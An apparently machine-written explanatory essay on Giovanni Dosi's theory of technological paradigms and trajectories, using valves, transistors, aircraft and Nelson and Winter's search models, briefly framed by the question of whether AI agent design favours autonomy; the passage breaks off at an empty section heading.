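# Dosi's technological paradigms and trajectories, and whether autonomy has become one in AI

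## What problem was Dosi trying to solve?

In the economics of innovation, a technological paradigm is engineers' shared model of which technical problems in their field matter, how to solve them and what counts as progress. Normal problem-solving within the paradigm improves the technology in a particular direction, called its technological trajectory. The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi set out both ideas in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (*Research Policy*, 1982). Scholars have since used them to study how tractors, aircraft and microchips developed.

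Dosi wanted to explain why inventors in an industry keep working on one kind of solution for decades and leave other kinds alone, which the economics of the 1970s explained badly. One question today is whether the design of AI agents (AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions to complete a task) has acquired a paradigm in Dosi's sense, where the better agent is the one that completes more without a person. If it has, engineers may be putting less effort into systems that a person can follow, steer and stop while they run.

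### Demand-pull and technology-push

Economists had two broad accounts of where inventions come from. In the demand-pull account, as Dosi laid it out, buyers show through their purchases which features of goods they value, and as their incomes grow, they spend more on goods with those features. Producers notice the change in sales and prices, then set their engineers to work on whatever buyers seem to want more of.

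The best evidence for this account came from patents. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the American economist Jacob Schmookler counted patents on capital goods (machines and equipment) and assigned each one to the industry that would use the invention. A patent on a railway coupling counted towards railways, whoever had invented it. Industries that invested more in equipment had more patents, roughly in proportion. Patents on railway equipment also tended to rise and fall after investment in railways did, as one would expect if the prospect of sales attracts inventors. Likewise, Americans kept patenting improvements to horseshoes through the nineteenth century, and lost interest only when engines began to replace the horse.

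Schmookler's comparison covered a small group of industries, and a wider test gave weaker support. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, by Scherer, sorted the patents of 443 US corporations by industry of use, across a comprehensive and finely divided set of manufacturing industries. The correlations between an industry's investment and the number of capital-goods inventions made for it were lower than Schmookler's but still substantial. They were at least as strong for inventions that one industry sold to another as for processes that a company invented for its own use. This helps the demand-pull case, since a supplier inventing for another industry has mainly the prospect of sales to guide it.

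Demand does seem to determine a good part of how much invention an industry gets, but the correlations don't show what inventors will invent. In the 1880s, householders, shopkeepers and town councils wanted brighter and cheaper light, and engineers offered them electric arc lamps, electric filament lamps and gas mantles, which made a gas flame glow far more brightly. Someone who knew only the size of the market for light could have predicted many lighting patents, but not which of these designs engineers would spend the next forty years developing.

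Dosi objected that the demand-pull account makes inventors passive, as though firms only had to pick a technique from a ready-made "black box" when demand arose. STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of the article, likewise describes demand-pull as the adoption of a given technology from a number of options. This account leaves out the work of finding out what is technically possible, which is most of what engineers do.

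Demand-pull theories also have trouble explaining the timing of inventions. People had always wanted cures for infectious disease, but the cures came when bacteriology made them possible. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made this point against Schmookler in 1974. The word "demand" is also a problem. Human needs have no limit, so a historian can describe almost any invention, in hindsight, as a response to one of them. Many of the case studies that demand-pull writers relied on had this weakness. They used "demand" for any need an innovator had noticed, which is much looser than the economist's definition, the quantity buyers will take at a given price.

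In the technology-push account, causation runs the other way. Scientists make discoveries, engineers turn them into techniques, and firms bring the techniques to market. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, gave the policy version in his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which urged the government to fund basic research because new products and industries grow out of it. Electronics and synthetic chemicals offer plenty of support for his view. But a scientific result usually permits many techniques, and technology-push gives no way to tell which of them firms will take up. When Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, nobody had a settled use for it. Eye surgery, steel cutting, supermarket barcode readers and telephone calls through glass fibre all came later, and what customers would pay for strongly influenced which of these uses engineers pursued.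 The extreme form of the account leaves out this influence, because in it causes run only from science to technology to the economy.

Dosi directed more of his criticism at demand-pull. According to von Tunzelmann, Malerba and colleagues (2008), in *Technological paradigms*, his idea appeared just as demand-pull models were displacing "science push" ones and lending support to a more market-centred politics. If science drives invention, governments should pay for laboratories, whereas if markets drive it, governments can mostly stand back. Von Tunzelmann and colleagues think the idea of a paradigm helps explain what each model gets right and wrong, and favours a mixture of markets and government.

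The two camps were still arguing years after the article appeared. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, described the argument as a frequent subject of debate among innovation researchers. Cimoli and Dosi (1995) described whether new opportunities arise mainly from "pure science" or from economic incentives as one of the field's intricate disputes.

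### Firms that search close to what they know

To explain direction, Dosi needed a different picture of inventors, and some of it goes back to Herbert Simon. Simon, an American political scientist and economist, had argued since the 1950s that human rationality is bounded. People have limited information, time and powers of calculation, so they cannot compare every option and take the best. Instead, he argued, they look at options one after another and stop at the first that is good enough, as someone selling a house might settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it.

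This description fits invention even better than it fits choice, because nobody has a list of possible inventions. Search, the effort by firms and engineers to find new or better techniques, usually stays close to the techniques they already know. Suppose a maker of electric kettles wants a model that boils faster. Its engineers try a more powerful heating element, then a thinner base, then a different position for the element. They don't start by studying microwaves or trying elements at random, because they have a heuristic, a rule of thumb about where to look for a solution and what not to try. Theirs might be "get more of the element touching the water".

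The American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of the firm from this material. In the standard textbook treatment, a firm knows a set of techniques and picks the most profitable one at current prices. In Nelson and Winter's theory, a firm runs on routines, regular ways of working that its staff have learned, such as how to set a price, what share of sales to spend on research, and what to check when a machine starts turning out faulty parts. The firm keeps its routines while profits are satisfactory and searches for new ones when profits fall short.

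In their computer simulations of the 1970s, Nelson and Winter made it an explicit rule that firms search near the techniques they already use. The more a technique differed from a firm's current one in the labour and capital needed per unit of output, the less likely the firm was to find it. Two firms facing the same prices could therefore end up with different techniques just because they started with different ones, which cannot happen in the textbook model of the firm.

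Search produces new techniques, and selection is the process by which markets, institutions or buyers keep some and drop others. If shoppers buy the faster of two kettles, for example, shops stop stocking the slower one and rival makers copy the faster one. Nelson and Winter stressed that selection need not be commercial. In medicine, for instance, doctors do much of the selecting through their professional judgement.

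Nelson and Winter (1977), in *In search of useful theory of innovation*, also observed that in some fields a whole industry searches in the same direction. One advance seems to lead inevitably to the next, and engineers do not seem to adjust the sequence much as costs and demand change. Nelson and Winter called such a path a natural trajectory, and gave the pursuit of larger scale and the mechanisation of manual work as common examples.

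Nelson and Winter's example from aviation was the DC-3, an American airliner of the 1930s with a metal skin, low wings and piston engines. Engineers believed that this layout had much unused potential, and for more than two decades they improved the engines, enlarged the aircraft and made it more efficient while keeping the layout. Nelson and Winter called such beliefs about what is feasible, or at least worth attempting, a technological regime.

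This is already most of a theory of the direction technology takes, and Dosi drew heavily on it. But "natural" describes how the path looks to an observer. Nelson and Winter said much less about where a belief like the one about the DC-3 comes from, why a whole profession comes to hold it at once, or how it ends.

### Paradigms and research programmes in science

Philosophers and historians of science had been arguing about scientific communities that agree on their problems for long periods and then change their minds wholesale. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, described such communities in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in the sense that matters most here, is an achievement so impressive that other researchers take it as the model for their own work. Kuhn called the everyday work that builds on a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to solving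 puzzles. Researchers assume that a puzzle can be solved in the paradigm's terms, and if they fail to solve it, they blame themselves before they blame the paradigm.

Kuhn describes how, for about sixty years after Newton's first calculation, astronomers who applied Newton's law of gravity to the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, got only half the movement they observed. A few people proposed changing the law, but most kept it and went on calculating, and in 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. In Kuhn's account, a community adopts a new paradigm only after stubborn failures accumulate and a rival model is available. He called that change a scientific revolution. Dosi was drawn to the overall pattern of long stretches of progress inside a frame that hardly anyone questions, with an occasional break. Demand-pull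 has trouble explaining that pattern, since what buyers want mostly changes gradually.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, analyzed the parts of the frame to explain how it guides work. He studied research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up. Under the negative heuristic, members respond to a failed prediction by adjusting secondary assumptions rather than the core. The programme's positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for what to do next.

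Lakatos illustrated the positive heuristic with Newton's work on the planets. Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed sun. He then let the sun and planet move round their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave the bodies size, and let them spin, wobble and pull on one another. He knew the early versions were false, and he needed few observations to see which problem came next, because the order of the problems followed from the programme. Similarly, an engineering team may know what next year's model must improve before any customer asks for it.

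Dosi used the vocabulary of both philosophers but, as the STEPS Centre notes, allowed that the likeness between science and technology might be tenuous. An obvious difference is that physicists judge one another's theories, while engineers also need customers, such as airlines, to buy what they design. Dosi therefore could not leave firms, prices and governments in the background, as Kuhn largely had.

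### Dosi at Sussex

Dosi wrote the article at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit, which the economist Christopher Freeman had founded in 1966. Its researchers studied innovation by examining particular industries and inventions, while most economists at the time treated technology as something that came from outside their models. Dosi had taken the unit's approach in a study of the European semiconductor industry, published in 1981.

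Semiconductors were hard to explain with either of the accounts Dosi rejected. Solid-state physics had made the transistor possible, and American military buyers had paid for many of the early chips, but neither fact explains why firms then spent decades making much the same device smaller. Dosi wanted to explain why technical change in an industry takes one of the many directions that science permits and buyers might pay for, keeps to it for years, and then sometimes switches to another.

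## What is a technological paradigm, and how does it narrow the search?

In his 1982 article, Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a model, or pattern, for solving a selected set of technical problems. The solutions draw on only some of the principles that natural science offers and only some of the available material technologies. The theory depends on this selection. Many problems, principles and materials might serve a given purpose, but the engineers in a field work with only a few of them.

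Dosi's trajectory is the pattern of "normal" problem-solving within a paradigm, and he took "normal" from Kuhn. Kupfer (1992), in *Uma Abordagem Neo-Schumpeteriana da Competitividade Industrial*, stresses that the word refers to norms and has little to do with averages. Engineers share rules for how to proceed and check a result, and most do similar work because they follow those rules.

Paradigms and trajectories both concern what engineers know as well as what they make, so Martinelli argues in *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory?* that studying products alone gives only a partial view of how a technology develops. Very different products can come from the same way of thinking, and a new way of thinking can at first produce something that looks like a minor variation on the old product.

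### The parts of a paradigm

Dosi identified a paradigm by the general task it serves, the materials it uses, the physical or chemical properties it exploits, and the characteristics that engineers try to improve. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, also include the heuristics engineers share, their idea of what the product should look like, and their view of what users want. One of their examples is the change in electronics from thermionic valves to solid-state components.

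A thermionic valve, or vacuum tube, is a glass bulb with the air pumped out. A current heats an electrode until it releases electrons, which cross the vacuum to another electrode. In a triode, a wire grid sits in the electrons' path, and a small change in the grid's voltage produces a large change in the current that gets across, so the triode can amplify a weak signal. It can also work as a switch, since the right grid voltage stops the current. A transistor does both jobs inside a solid piece of semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon whose conductivity engineers can adjust by adding tiny amounts of other elements. It needs no vacuum or heater.

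Valves and transistors serve the same general task, but their engineers had different problems. A valve's heater wastes power and warms everything around it. Gas leaks into the bulb and spoils the vacuum, and after some thousands of hours the heater burns out or the electrode wears out. Valve engineers worked on all of these problems, which arise from the valve itself. An engineer who asks how to make the heater waste less power has already assumed that there will be a heater. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, make a related point about machine tools. Running a tool faster requires harder cutting materials, which in turn require changes to other parts of the machine. Because solving one problem leads to the next, engineers can stay busy for years without asking whether they should be working on something else.

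The scientific principles differed too. Valve engineers used the physics of electrons leaving hot surfaces and moving through a vacuum, and they worked with glass, tungsten, nickel, chemical coatings and pumps. Solid-state engineers used the quantum theory of how electrons behave in crystals, and needed to grow extremely pure crystals. Knowledge of one field gave little help with the other. If a valve laboratory wanted a better amplifier, its staff could try a new electrode coating within days, but they would have needed different training and equipment to try a crystal. So an option can drop out without anybody judging its merits.

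Heuristics narrow the search further. A valve designer knew that placing a grid closer to the heated electrode would usually give more amplification, and that a better coating would release electrons at a lower temperature. In microelectronics the main heuristic has been to make components smaller. Dosi and Nelson list the lines of work that follow from it, including equipment that draws ever finer circuits and the programming logic to go on the chip. Martinelli gives Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every two years or so, as an example of a heuristic that has lasted through several generations of chips. Strictly, Moore's Law is a forecast and "make it smaller" is the heuristic, but chip companies planned by the forecast, so in practice their engineers used it to decide how much smaller to make the components.

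Martinelli cites Walter Vincenti, an American aeronautical engineer and historian, who likened someone looking for new technical knowledge to a blind person walking down an unfamiliar passage, feeling for the walls with a cane. The person doesn't know what is at the far end, but their steps aren't random, because the cane and the walls limit where they can step next.

A paradigm also contains criteria for judging one design better than another. For valves, according to Dosi and Nelson, the main ones were heat loss, vacuum quality, miniaturisation and reliability over time. When solid-state components arrived, heat loss mattered relatively less and miniaturisation far more. Valve engineers had already worked hard on miniaturisation, and during the Second World War they made valves small and tough enough to work inside an artillery shell. But a valve needs a heater, a bulb and a gap for electrons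 to cross, which limited how far it could be shrunk. In solid-state work, most other improvements followed from reducing size. Vacuum quality ceased to be a criterion because solid-state components have no vacuum.

In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, Perez (2009) notes that people expect each new microprocessor to be smaller, faster, cheaper and more versatile, whereas in the 1950s and 1960s they expected cars and aircraft to get bigger but not more versatile. A designer who proposed a smaller airliner in 1960 would have had to justify its size more than one who proposed a larger airliner.

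Engineers also have in mind an example of what the product looks like, an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. For valves it was the triode. When engineers in the 1920s wanted better performance at high frequencies, they added a second grid to the triode to make the tetrode, and when the tetrode had faults of its own, they added a third grid to make the pentode. Each time, they started from the device they already had. The transistor replaced the valve as the exemplar, but engineers kept another exemplar, the circuit of separate components wired together. They first used transistors much as they had used valves, one at a time, and only later put many of them on one piece of silicon. Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* describes the single transistor as a transitional device for this reason. The start of the solid-state paradigm is hard to date exactly because its parts did not all arrive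 together.

The last part of a paradigm is a picture of the user. Dosi and Nelson write of the "purported" needs of users, and the word fits because the picture belongs to the engineers and may be wrong. Most valves went into radios, broadcasting equipment and, in wartime, radar. A family with a radio in the living room could plug it into the wall and wait half a minute for the valves to warm up, so power consumption and warm-up time were tolerable faults. They were much less tolerable in a telephone exchange, which needs a great many switches that work for decades, or in a computer. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 valves, and its operators spent much of their time finding the ones that had failed. As long as engineers had the radio listener in mind, few people in the field were looking for a switch that needed no warm-up and never wore out.

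### The exclusion effect

Dosi wrote that paradigms have a "powerful exclusion effect". They focus the efforts and imagination of engineers and their organisations in rather precise directions, and leave them in a sense blind to other technological possibilities. Kupfer describes the effect as reducing in advance the number of ways a technology might develop.

The exclusion effect operates before an alternative is even considered. If a company builds a prototype of an unusual engine, finds that it uses too much fuel and drops it, the company has rejected the engine on evidence, though perhaps wrongly. Under the exclusion effect, nobody proposes the engine, so nobody builds it or compares it with anything. In the textbook model of the firm from the previous section, every technique is on the list and price decides among them, whereas in Dosi's account most techniques that science would allow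 never get onto the list. Markets choose only among products that engineers have thought of and firms have made. In a passage that Kupfer quotes, Dosi used a biological metaphor, saying that the economic and social environment first selects the direction of the mutations and then selects among the mutants.

Even when engineers test an alternative, a paradigm can bias them through the criteria they use to judge it. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) records that Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, announced the invention of the transistor, a small and efficient amplifying device, in the summer of 1948. Early transistors were noisier than good valves, could handle less power, worked badly at high frequencies and varied from one to the next. An engineer who scored them on a valve maker's list of requirements would have found them poor. But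 others could look at the same measurements and disagree, which they cannot do if nobody tests the alternative.

The exclusion effect is hard to prove because designs that engineers never considered leave no records, whereas rejected designs leave test reports and letters. Historians can always imagine possibilities that engineers "missed", so the best evidence comes from cases where somebody proposed an idea and the field ignored it. Julius Lilienfeld, a physicist who had moved from Germany to the United States, filed patents from 1925 onwards for an amplifier with no vacuum, in which a voltage would control the current through a thin film of semiconductor. The design is close in outline to the field-effect transistors in present-day chips, but the valve industry did not pursue it.

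This may have been blindness, but engineers who had studied Lilienfeld's patents carefully might also reasonably have put them aside. Nobody in the 1920s could make semiconductor films pure enough for such a device to work well, and there is no good evidence that Lilienfeld ever had a useful one. A field's neglect of an alternative therefore does not by itself show an exclusion effect. One also needs to know whether people in the industry considered the idea and had a reason to drop it, or whether it never came up.

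The blindness is also only partial. Invention & Technology, an American magazine on the history of engineering, reports that few scientists after the Second World War were looking for a revolution in electronics, because radar, sonar and radio had just done so well. Yet the transistor came out of an organisation that used valves on a very large scale. The magazine credits Mervin Kelly, the research director at Bell Labs, with seeing that valves had serious limitations because they depended on heat, especially in equipment that had to be reliable for a long time, as in telephone networks. Kelly understood valves as well as anyone, but he had a different user in mind from most of the industry. The exclusion effect is therefore best read as a claim about where most of a field's effort and imagination go, which leaves room for a few people with unusual needs to look elsewhere.

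Kupfer's harder objection is that if a paradigm really closes off the alternatives, the theory cannot explain how a new paradigm ever appears. It requires the exclusion effect to have weakened at some point but gives no reason for this. He thinks Dosi inherited the problem from Kuhn and made the theory looser by mixing Kuhn's paradigms with Lakatos's research programmes, which Kupfer considers incompatible. At Bell Labs the weakening can be explained, because telephone engineers had a reason to look beyond valves that radio engineers lacked. But that reason comes from the history of the telephone network and, as Kupfer's objection implies, could not have been deduced from the valve paradigm.

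Engineers still benefit from a paradigm, because a laboratory that tried to pursue every physically possible amplifier would never finish one. By agreeing on a narrow set of problems, valve engineers could build on each other's results, and between 1910 and 1945 they turned an erratic laboratory device into one that could steer a gun or carry a telephone call across a continent. That focus left them less attention for other things. Their progress also made the valve harder to abandon, because the next improvement to a familiar device tends to be cheaper than the first step towards a new one.

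### Movement along trade-offs

Progress within a paradigm usually involves several measures at once. Dosi and Nelson describe the development of aircraft in terms of engine power, take-off weight, cruising speed, cruising range and wing loading, which is the weight that each square metre of wing has to carry. Improving one of these often makes another worse. A designer who wants more range must add fuel, the fuel adds weight, and the heavier aircraft needs more power or a larger wing, each of which has its own drawbacks. At any given time, what engineers know limits the combinations a designer can achieve.

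Dosi described a trajectory as the movement of such trade-offs over time. Suppose that a plane of a certain weight can fly 2,000 kilometres at 300 kilometres an hour, or 1,500 kilometres at 350. If better engines later allow a plane of the same weight to fly 2,500 kilometres at 300, or 2,000 at 350, the trade-off between speed and range remains but is less severe, which counts as progress within the paradigm. Engineers choose a combination of speed and range to suit a customer, and over the years their work improves the combinations available.

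Each design can be written as a list of values (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), one for each characteristic that matters, with every characteristic scored so that more is better. A design is on the frontier if no other known design is at least as good on every characteristic and better on at least one. The trajectory is the outward movement of this frontier. Dosi used "technological frontier" in a similar sense, for the highest level anyone has reached along a path on the relevant technical and economic dimensions. He pictured the trajectory as a cylinder in a space with one dimension for each characteristic. Designs can lie anywhere inside the cylinder, and the nature of the paradigm sets its boundaries.

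The cylinder matters for the theory because one would not expect it if engineers could reshape technologies at will. Customers differ in their tastes, and users of equipment differ in their technical requirements and in the prices they face. So if technologies were perfectly malleable, Dosi and Nelson argue, products would spread out over time to fill more and more of the possible combinations of characteristics. They report that researchers who plotted the main characteristics of a product over time have generally found that designs keep to a small part of the space. How solid that finding is depends on which technologies researchers have measured and how.

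Dosi and Nelson call any advance along a trajectory "normal", however large or rapid, and keep "radical" for innovations linked to a change of paradigm. The number of transistors on a chip rose from a few thousand in the early 1970s to many billions today, and nearly all of that is normal progress in their sense. The first transistor was radical, even though it was no great improvement on a valve for most purposes.

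Dosi and Nelson caution that a trajectory confines variety but does not end it. Producers go on trying different trade-offs within the paradigm, and the market selects among them slowly and imperfectly. Military and civil aircraft, for instance, have followed distinct trajectories. Chip makers also pursued different trade-offs. In the 1960s engineers developed CMOS, a kind of transistor circuit that used very little power but was slow. It went into digital watches, while the makers of large computers preferred faster circuits that ran hot. As chips became denser, heat became the obstacle for everyone, and by the 1990s large computers had also switched to CMOS, which had begun as a minor variant within the paradigm.

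A trajectory also reduces uncertainty without removing it. Engineers who share a paradigm can extend the past trend to predict roughly what products will be able to do some years ahead, but they can't tell how long an advance will take, what it will cost or who will manage it. Dosi and Nelson use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where one cannot. A trajectory does not turn uncertainty into risk, and firms go on making systematic mistakes about the cost of research and the demand for new products. In the 1980s, chip makers could be fairly confident that circuits would keep shrinking, but much less confident about how to print them. IBM spent heavily on printing circuits with X-rays, a method that never went into mass production. Many in the industry expected to be using extreme ultraviolet light by the mid-2000s, but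 that took until about 2019.

### Comparing two paradigms

Engineers working within a paradigm mostly agree about what makes a design better. They may disagree when comparing paradigms, because the criteria differ from one paradigm to another. Dosi doubted that anyone could establish in advance that one technological path was superior to another, though people can compare paths afterwards once they have chosen some indicators.

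People can agree on every measurement of two technologies and still rank them differently, because they give the measurements different weights. Suppose someone in 1950 scores a valve and a transistor out of ten. The valve gets 9 for signal power and 2 for compactness, and the transistor gets 3 and 9. A builder of radio transmitters cares mostly about power and gives it a weight of 0.8, with 0.2 for compactness, so the valve scores 7.6 and the transistor 4.2. A maker of hearing aids reverses the weights, so the valve scores 3.4 and the transistor 7.8. Hearing-aid makers did in fact adopt transistors very early, despite the noise, while broadcasters kept valves in their most powerful transmitters for decades.

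Paradigms are hard to compare because they weight criteria differently, and also because some criteria apply to only one of them. Engineers can't sensibly score a transistor on its vacuum or a valve on the purity of its crystal. An engineer could spend a career becoming expert in a measure that then became irrelevant.

The difficulty of comparing paradigms is easy to exaggerate, though, because there is often a common measure by the time one has replaced another. Such a measure is scarce at the beginning, when people have to decide where to put their effort. Valves and transistors both amplify and switch, and a customer can ask what each costs to buy and run for a given job. Dosi and Nelson reproduce figures from the economist William Nordhaus that track the performance of computing across several families of devices. Once everyone has agreed that the job is computing, the transistor's superiority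 is about as objective as any fact in economics. But in 1948 most electronics engineers did not think of computing as the main job of a switch, and that view took hold partly because transistors made it possible. Even now, not everyone judges the two by the same measure. Many electric guitarists pay extra for valve amplifiers because they like the distortion that radio engineers spent decades trying to prevent.

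### Dominant designs, guideposts and techno-economic paradigms

Several other terms describe stable patterns in technology. Cimoli and Dosi say that these terms overlap heavily and that the names are not so important. That is fair for many purposes, but a few of the differences affect what counts as evidence for a paradigm.

A dominant design is a product layout that most producers in an industry come to share. Dosi and Nelson define it as a set of core design concepts built into the main components, together with an architecture that fits the components together. By the late 1920s, most cars had an enclosed steel body, a petrol engine at the front and driven wheels at the back. A paradigm, by contrast, covers the knowledge and methods behind the products. The two are easy to confuse because they often arrive together.

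The pharmaceutical industry has a paradigm without a dominant design. Drug company researchers share a body of knowledge and a characteristic heuristic, which is to find a molecule that will act on a particular receptor involved in a disease. The resulting molecules need not look alike, even when they treat the same condition. Drugs for high blood pressure, for example, include several families that have quite different chemical structures and work in different ways. Dosi and Nelson remark that such molecules are unlikely to resemble each other even as much as a 1937 Volkswagen Beetle resembles a 2000 Ferrari. The lack of a standard product therefore does not mean that drug research lacks a common direction.

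The opposite error is to see a new paradigm in every new model. Martinelli studied seven generations of telephone switches, the equipment that connects one caller to another. The hardware changed a good deal between generations, but engineers carried over the same heuristics, and she found a new paradigm only in the mid-1990s. Her test was whether engineers had changed the problems they worked on and how they approached them. This test is stricter than asking whether the product looks different, and it takes more work because someone has to read what the engineers wrote.

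The economist Devendra Sahal used the term technological guidepost for a basic artefact whose technical and economic characteristics engineers keep improving over a long period. The DC-3 airliner is a good example. Dosi and Nelson note that a guidepost is close to a dominant design. Both are close to what this section has called the exemplar. The term doesn't cover the rest of the paradigm, which includes the physics, the list of problems and the picture of the user. Two groups of engineers could start from the same aircraft and develop it in different directions if they disagreed about what passengers wanted.

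The remaining term, "techno-economic paradigm", was used by Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan economist, and Christopher Freeman for a model of best practice that spreads through a whole economy during a technological revolution. Perez counts five such revolutions, from the mechanised cotton mill of 1771 to the microprocessor of 1971. She writes that she adopted the term in 1984, in place of "technological style", to connect her idea with Dosi's. Dosi's paradigms guide the people who design a technology, such as chip engineers, while a techno-economic paradigm also guides people who don't, such as bank managers who reorganise their branches around computers. Dosi and Nelson treat it as a constellation of paradigms in their own narrower sense, and consider it close to what other economists call general purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are used almost everywhere.

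Kupfer thinks the techno-economic paradigm is one of the generalisations that obscure more than they clarify, and that the idea of a paradigm works better the more narrowly the technology is defined and the more uniform it is. The valve example supports him. One can list the problems, materials and criteria of valve engineers and check whether transistor engineers had different ones. It would be far harder to write such a list for "the age of information", and harder still to say which possibilities everyone in it had failed to consider.

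## Why does engineering effort keep building on the same path?

The exclusion effect keeps engineers from thinking of some alternatives, but they often know about an alternative and stay with their present technique anyway. Much of the reason is practical. Years of work on one technique give a firm experienced staff, suitable machines and a long record of what goes wrong, and most of that loses its value if the firm switches.

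In *Technology and the Economy*, Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002) call this kind of learning local, because search stays close to known techniques, and cumulative, because each development builds on earlier experience of making and improving things.

### What a firm knows how to do

Some of an engineer's knowledge is tacit, meaning the engineer cannot fully put it into words. Dosi and Nelson compare a technology to a recipe. The written part covers the ingredients and the steps, and cooks learn the rest from each other by example. They bet that most people would rank English cooks below French, Chinese, Italian or Indian ones even if all followed identical recipes.

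Physicists have had the same trouble with lasers. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The design was in print, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from the published articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Machines also tie a firm to a technique. A car maker that presses bodies from sheet steel already owns presses, dies and welding robots, so it can try a thinner steel on its existing line. To try a carbon-fibre body, it would need moulds, ovens and people who understand resins, and its welders' skill would be of little use. The carbon-fibre body might be better, but finding out would cost far more than testing the steel.

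The knowledge is also spread across many people. No single employee of a car company knows how to make a car. The company can make one because each person has practised responding to what colleagues send them, such as a half-finished door or a report on last month's expenses. Dosi and Nelson call a firm's ability to carry out such a large task a "capability", and treat capabilities as made up of routines. Dosi and colleagues add that routines also limit conflict between people whose interests differ. A new technique can therefore reopen old arguments about who does which job and who reports to whom.

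Cimoli and Dosi say that a firm with an inferior technique does not adopt the best one in its industry "because it does not know how to do it". They think the firm would probably still lag if someone gave it the blueprints and even the machines. Patents matter less to this argument because a firm with similar capabilities can often design around a patent and copy the invention quickly, while a firm without those capabilities may fail to copy even an unpatented one.

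Productivity gaps within industries fit this account. Dosi and Nelson cite Chad Syverson, who found that within narrowly defined industries, labour productivity at the 90th percentile was on average more than four times that at the 10th. Other studies show that such gaps last for years. Differences in the age of firms' equipment explain some of the gap, so it does not reflect know-how alone. But gaps this wide should not persist if firms could adopt better techniques as easily as the textbook model assumes.

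### Opportunity, cumulativeness and appropriability

Past work holds engineers to a path much more strongly in some fields than in others. Economists of innovation usually describe these differences with three terms.

Technological opportunity is how much improvement a given search effort is likely to yield. Dosi and Nelson report that the fields that advance fastest tend to have a strong applied science or engineering discipline behind them, and governments have paid for much of that science. Practice can still come before theory. Engineers had working steam engines well before Sadi Carnot explained in 1824 what limits their efficiency.

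The sources of opportunity also differ between industries. Keith Pavitt, a researcher at Sussex, sorted industries in 1984 partly by where their improvements came from. Clothing and textile firms got most of theirs by buying better machinery from suppliers. Electronics and drug companies depended much more on science, some of which they did themselves.

Cumulativeness is the degree to which past success in a line of work raises the chance of further success in it. The sociologist Robert Merton called a similar pattern among scientists the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. Cumulativeness tends to be stronger where firms generate their own knowledge, because rivals can't simply buy the same advance, as they can when a clothing firm improves by buying a new sewing machine.

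Knowledge may accumulate within a single firm or across a whole field, and Dosi and Nelson cite Intel as a case of both. Knowledge can also keep accumulating in an industry while the leading firm struggles to fit a new business alongside its old one, as in the research they cite on IBM's trouble with the personal computer and Microsoft's with the web browser.

Appropriability is how much of the gains from an innovation the innovator can keep. Patents are very important for protecting those gains in pharmaceuticals. In most industries, a 1980s survey by Richard Levin and colleagues found that firms relied mainly on getting to market first, moving down the learning curve quickly, and good marketing. More than 90% of the industries surveyed had at least one effective way to protect new products, and about three-quarters had one for new processes.

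Dosi and Nelson see no evidence that, beyond some minimum, firms search steadily harder the more of the gains they can keep, and attribute differences in the pace of progress mainly to opportunity. Strong protection can even slow a field down. Dosi and Nelson think the Wright brothers' patent on steering and stabilising aircraft probably delayed later progress in aviation, because people spent time and money fighting it in court.

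In Cornwall, by contrast, the engineers in charge of the mines' steam pumps shared what they learned. From 1811 a monthly publication reported how much water each engine raised for a given amount of coal. Few of the engineers took out patents, and the engines improved quickly. So progress can be highly cumulative even when no single firm can keep much of the benefit.

Appropriability may still influence the direction of search, even if it has little effect on the total amount. A firm that profits mainly from being ahead of its rivals has a reason to keep working where it already has a lead. It would lose that lead, as well as its know-how, if it switched to a new path.

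### Nelson and Winter's two-stage search

Nelson and Winter put these ideas into a simple model of search, which many later economists have adapted. In the first stage, a firm may find a new technique, and the more it spends on search, the more likely it is to find one. In the second stage, chance determines how good the new technique is, and techniques close to the firm's current one are the most likely to be found. The firm keeps its old technique if the new one is worse.

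As an invented example, suppose a firm needs 10 hours of labour to make one unit of its product. Its research budget gives it an even chance each year of finding a new technique, which is equally likely to need any amount of labour from 10% less to 10% more than the current one. Half of the techniques it finds are therefore useless, and it improves about once every four years, by 5% on average. If it gets down to 9.5 hours, the next technique it finds will need within 10% of 9.5 hours.

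Suppose a rival needs only 7 hours. Even if every improvement were as large as the model allows, the lagging firm would need at least four to match it. At the typical size, it would need about seven improvements, which would take about 28 years of searching at its present budget, and the rival would also have improved by then.

In the model, opportunity is the range of the draws, so a firm in a richer field might find improvements of up to 30%, while most draws in a poor field would be bad. Cumulativeness comes from centring the draws on the firm's own technique. If both firms instead drew from a range that depended on public science, the lagging firm could catch up in one lucky draw. Appropriability is the difficulty of copying, which modellers usually represent as a separate chance that a firm will find its rival's technique.

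Nelson and Winter assume in their model that firms search locally, so the model cannot show that real firms do. Dosi and Nelson also concede that most such models rest on the somewhat extreme assumption that firms spend a fixed share on research and reconsider only when their results become unsatisfactory.

Economists can test the local-search assumption with patent records, and a firm's past patents do help to predict its new ones. *Local Search and the Evolution of Technological Capabilities* proposes a measure of how closely a firm's research stays to its earlier work, and applies it to the ten largest Japanese semiconductor producers between 1982 and 1992. Such empirical work seems more useful than further modelling. Pavitt reviewed the research that followed Nelson and Winter's 1982 book and judged that understanding of knowledge in the economy had advanced most where researchers brought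 in evidence, and least where the discussion was mainly theoretical.

### Stopping on a lower peak

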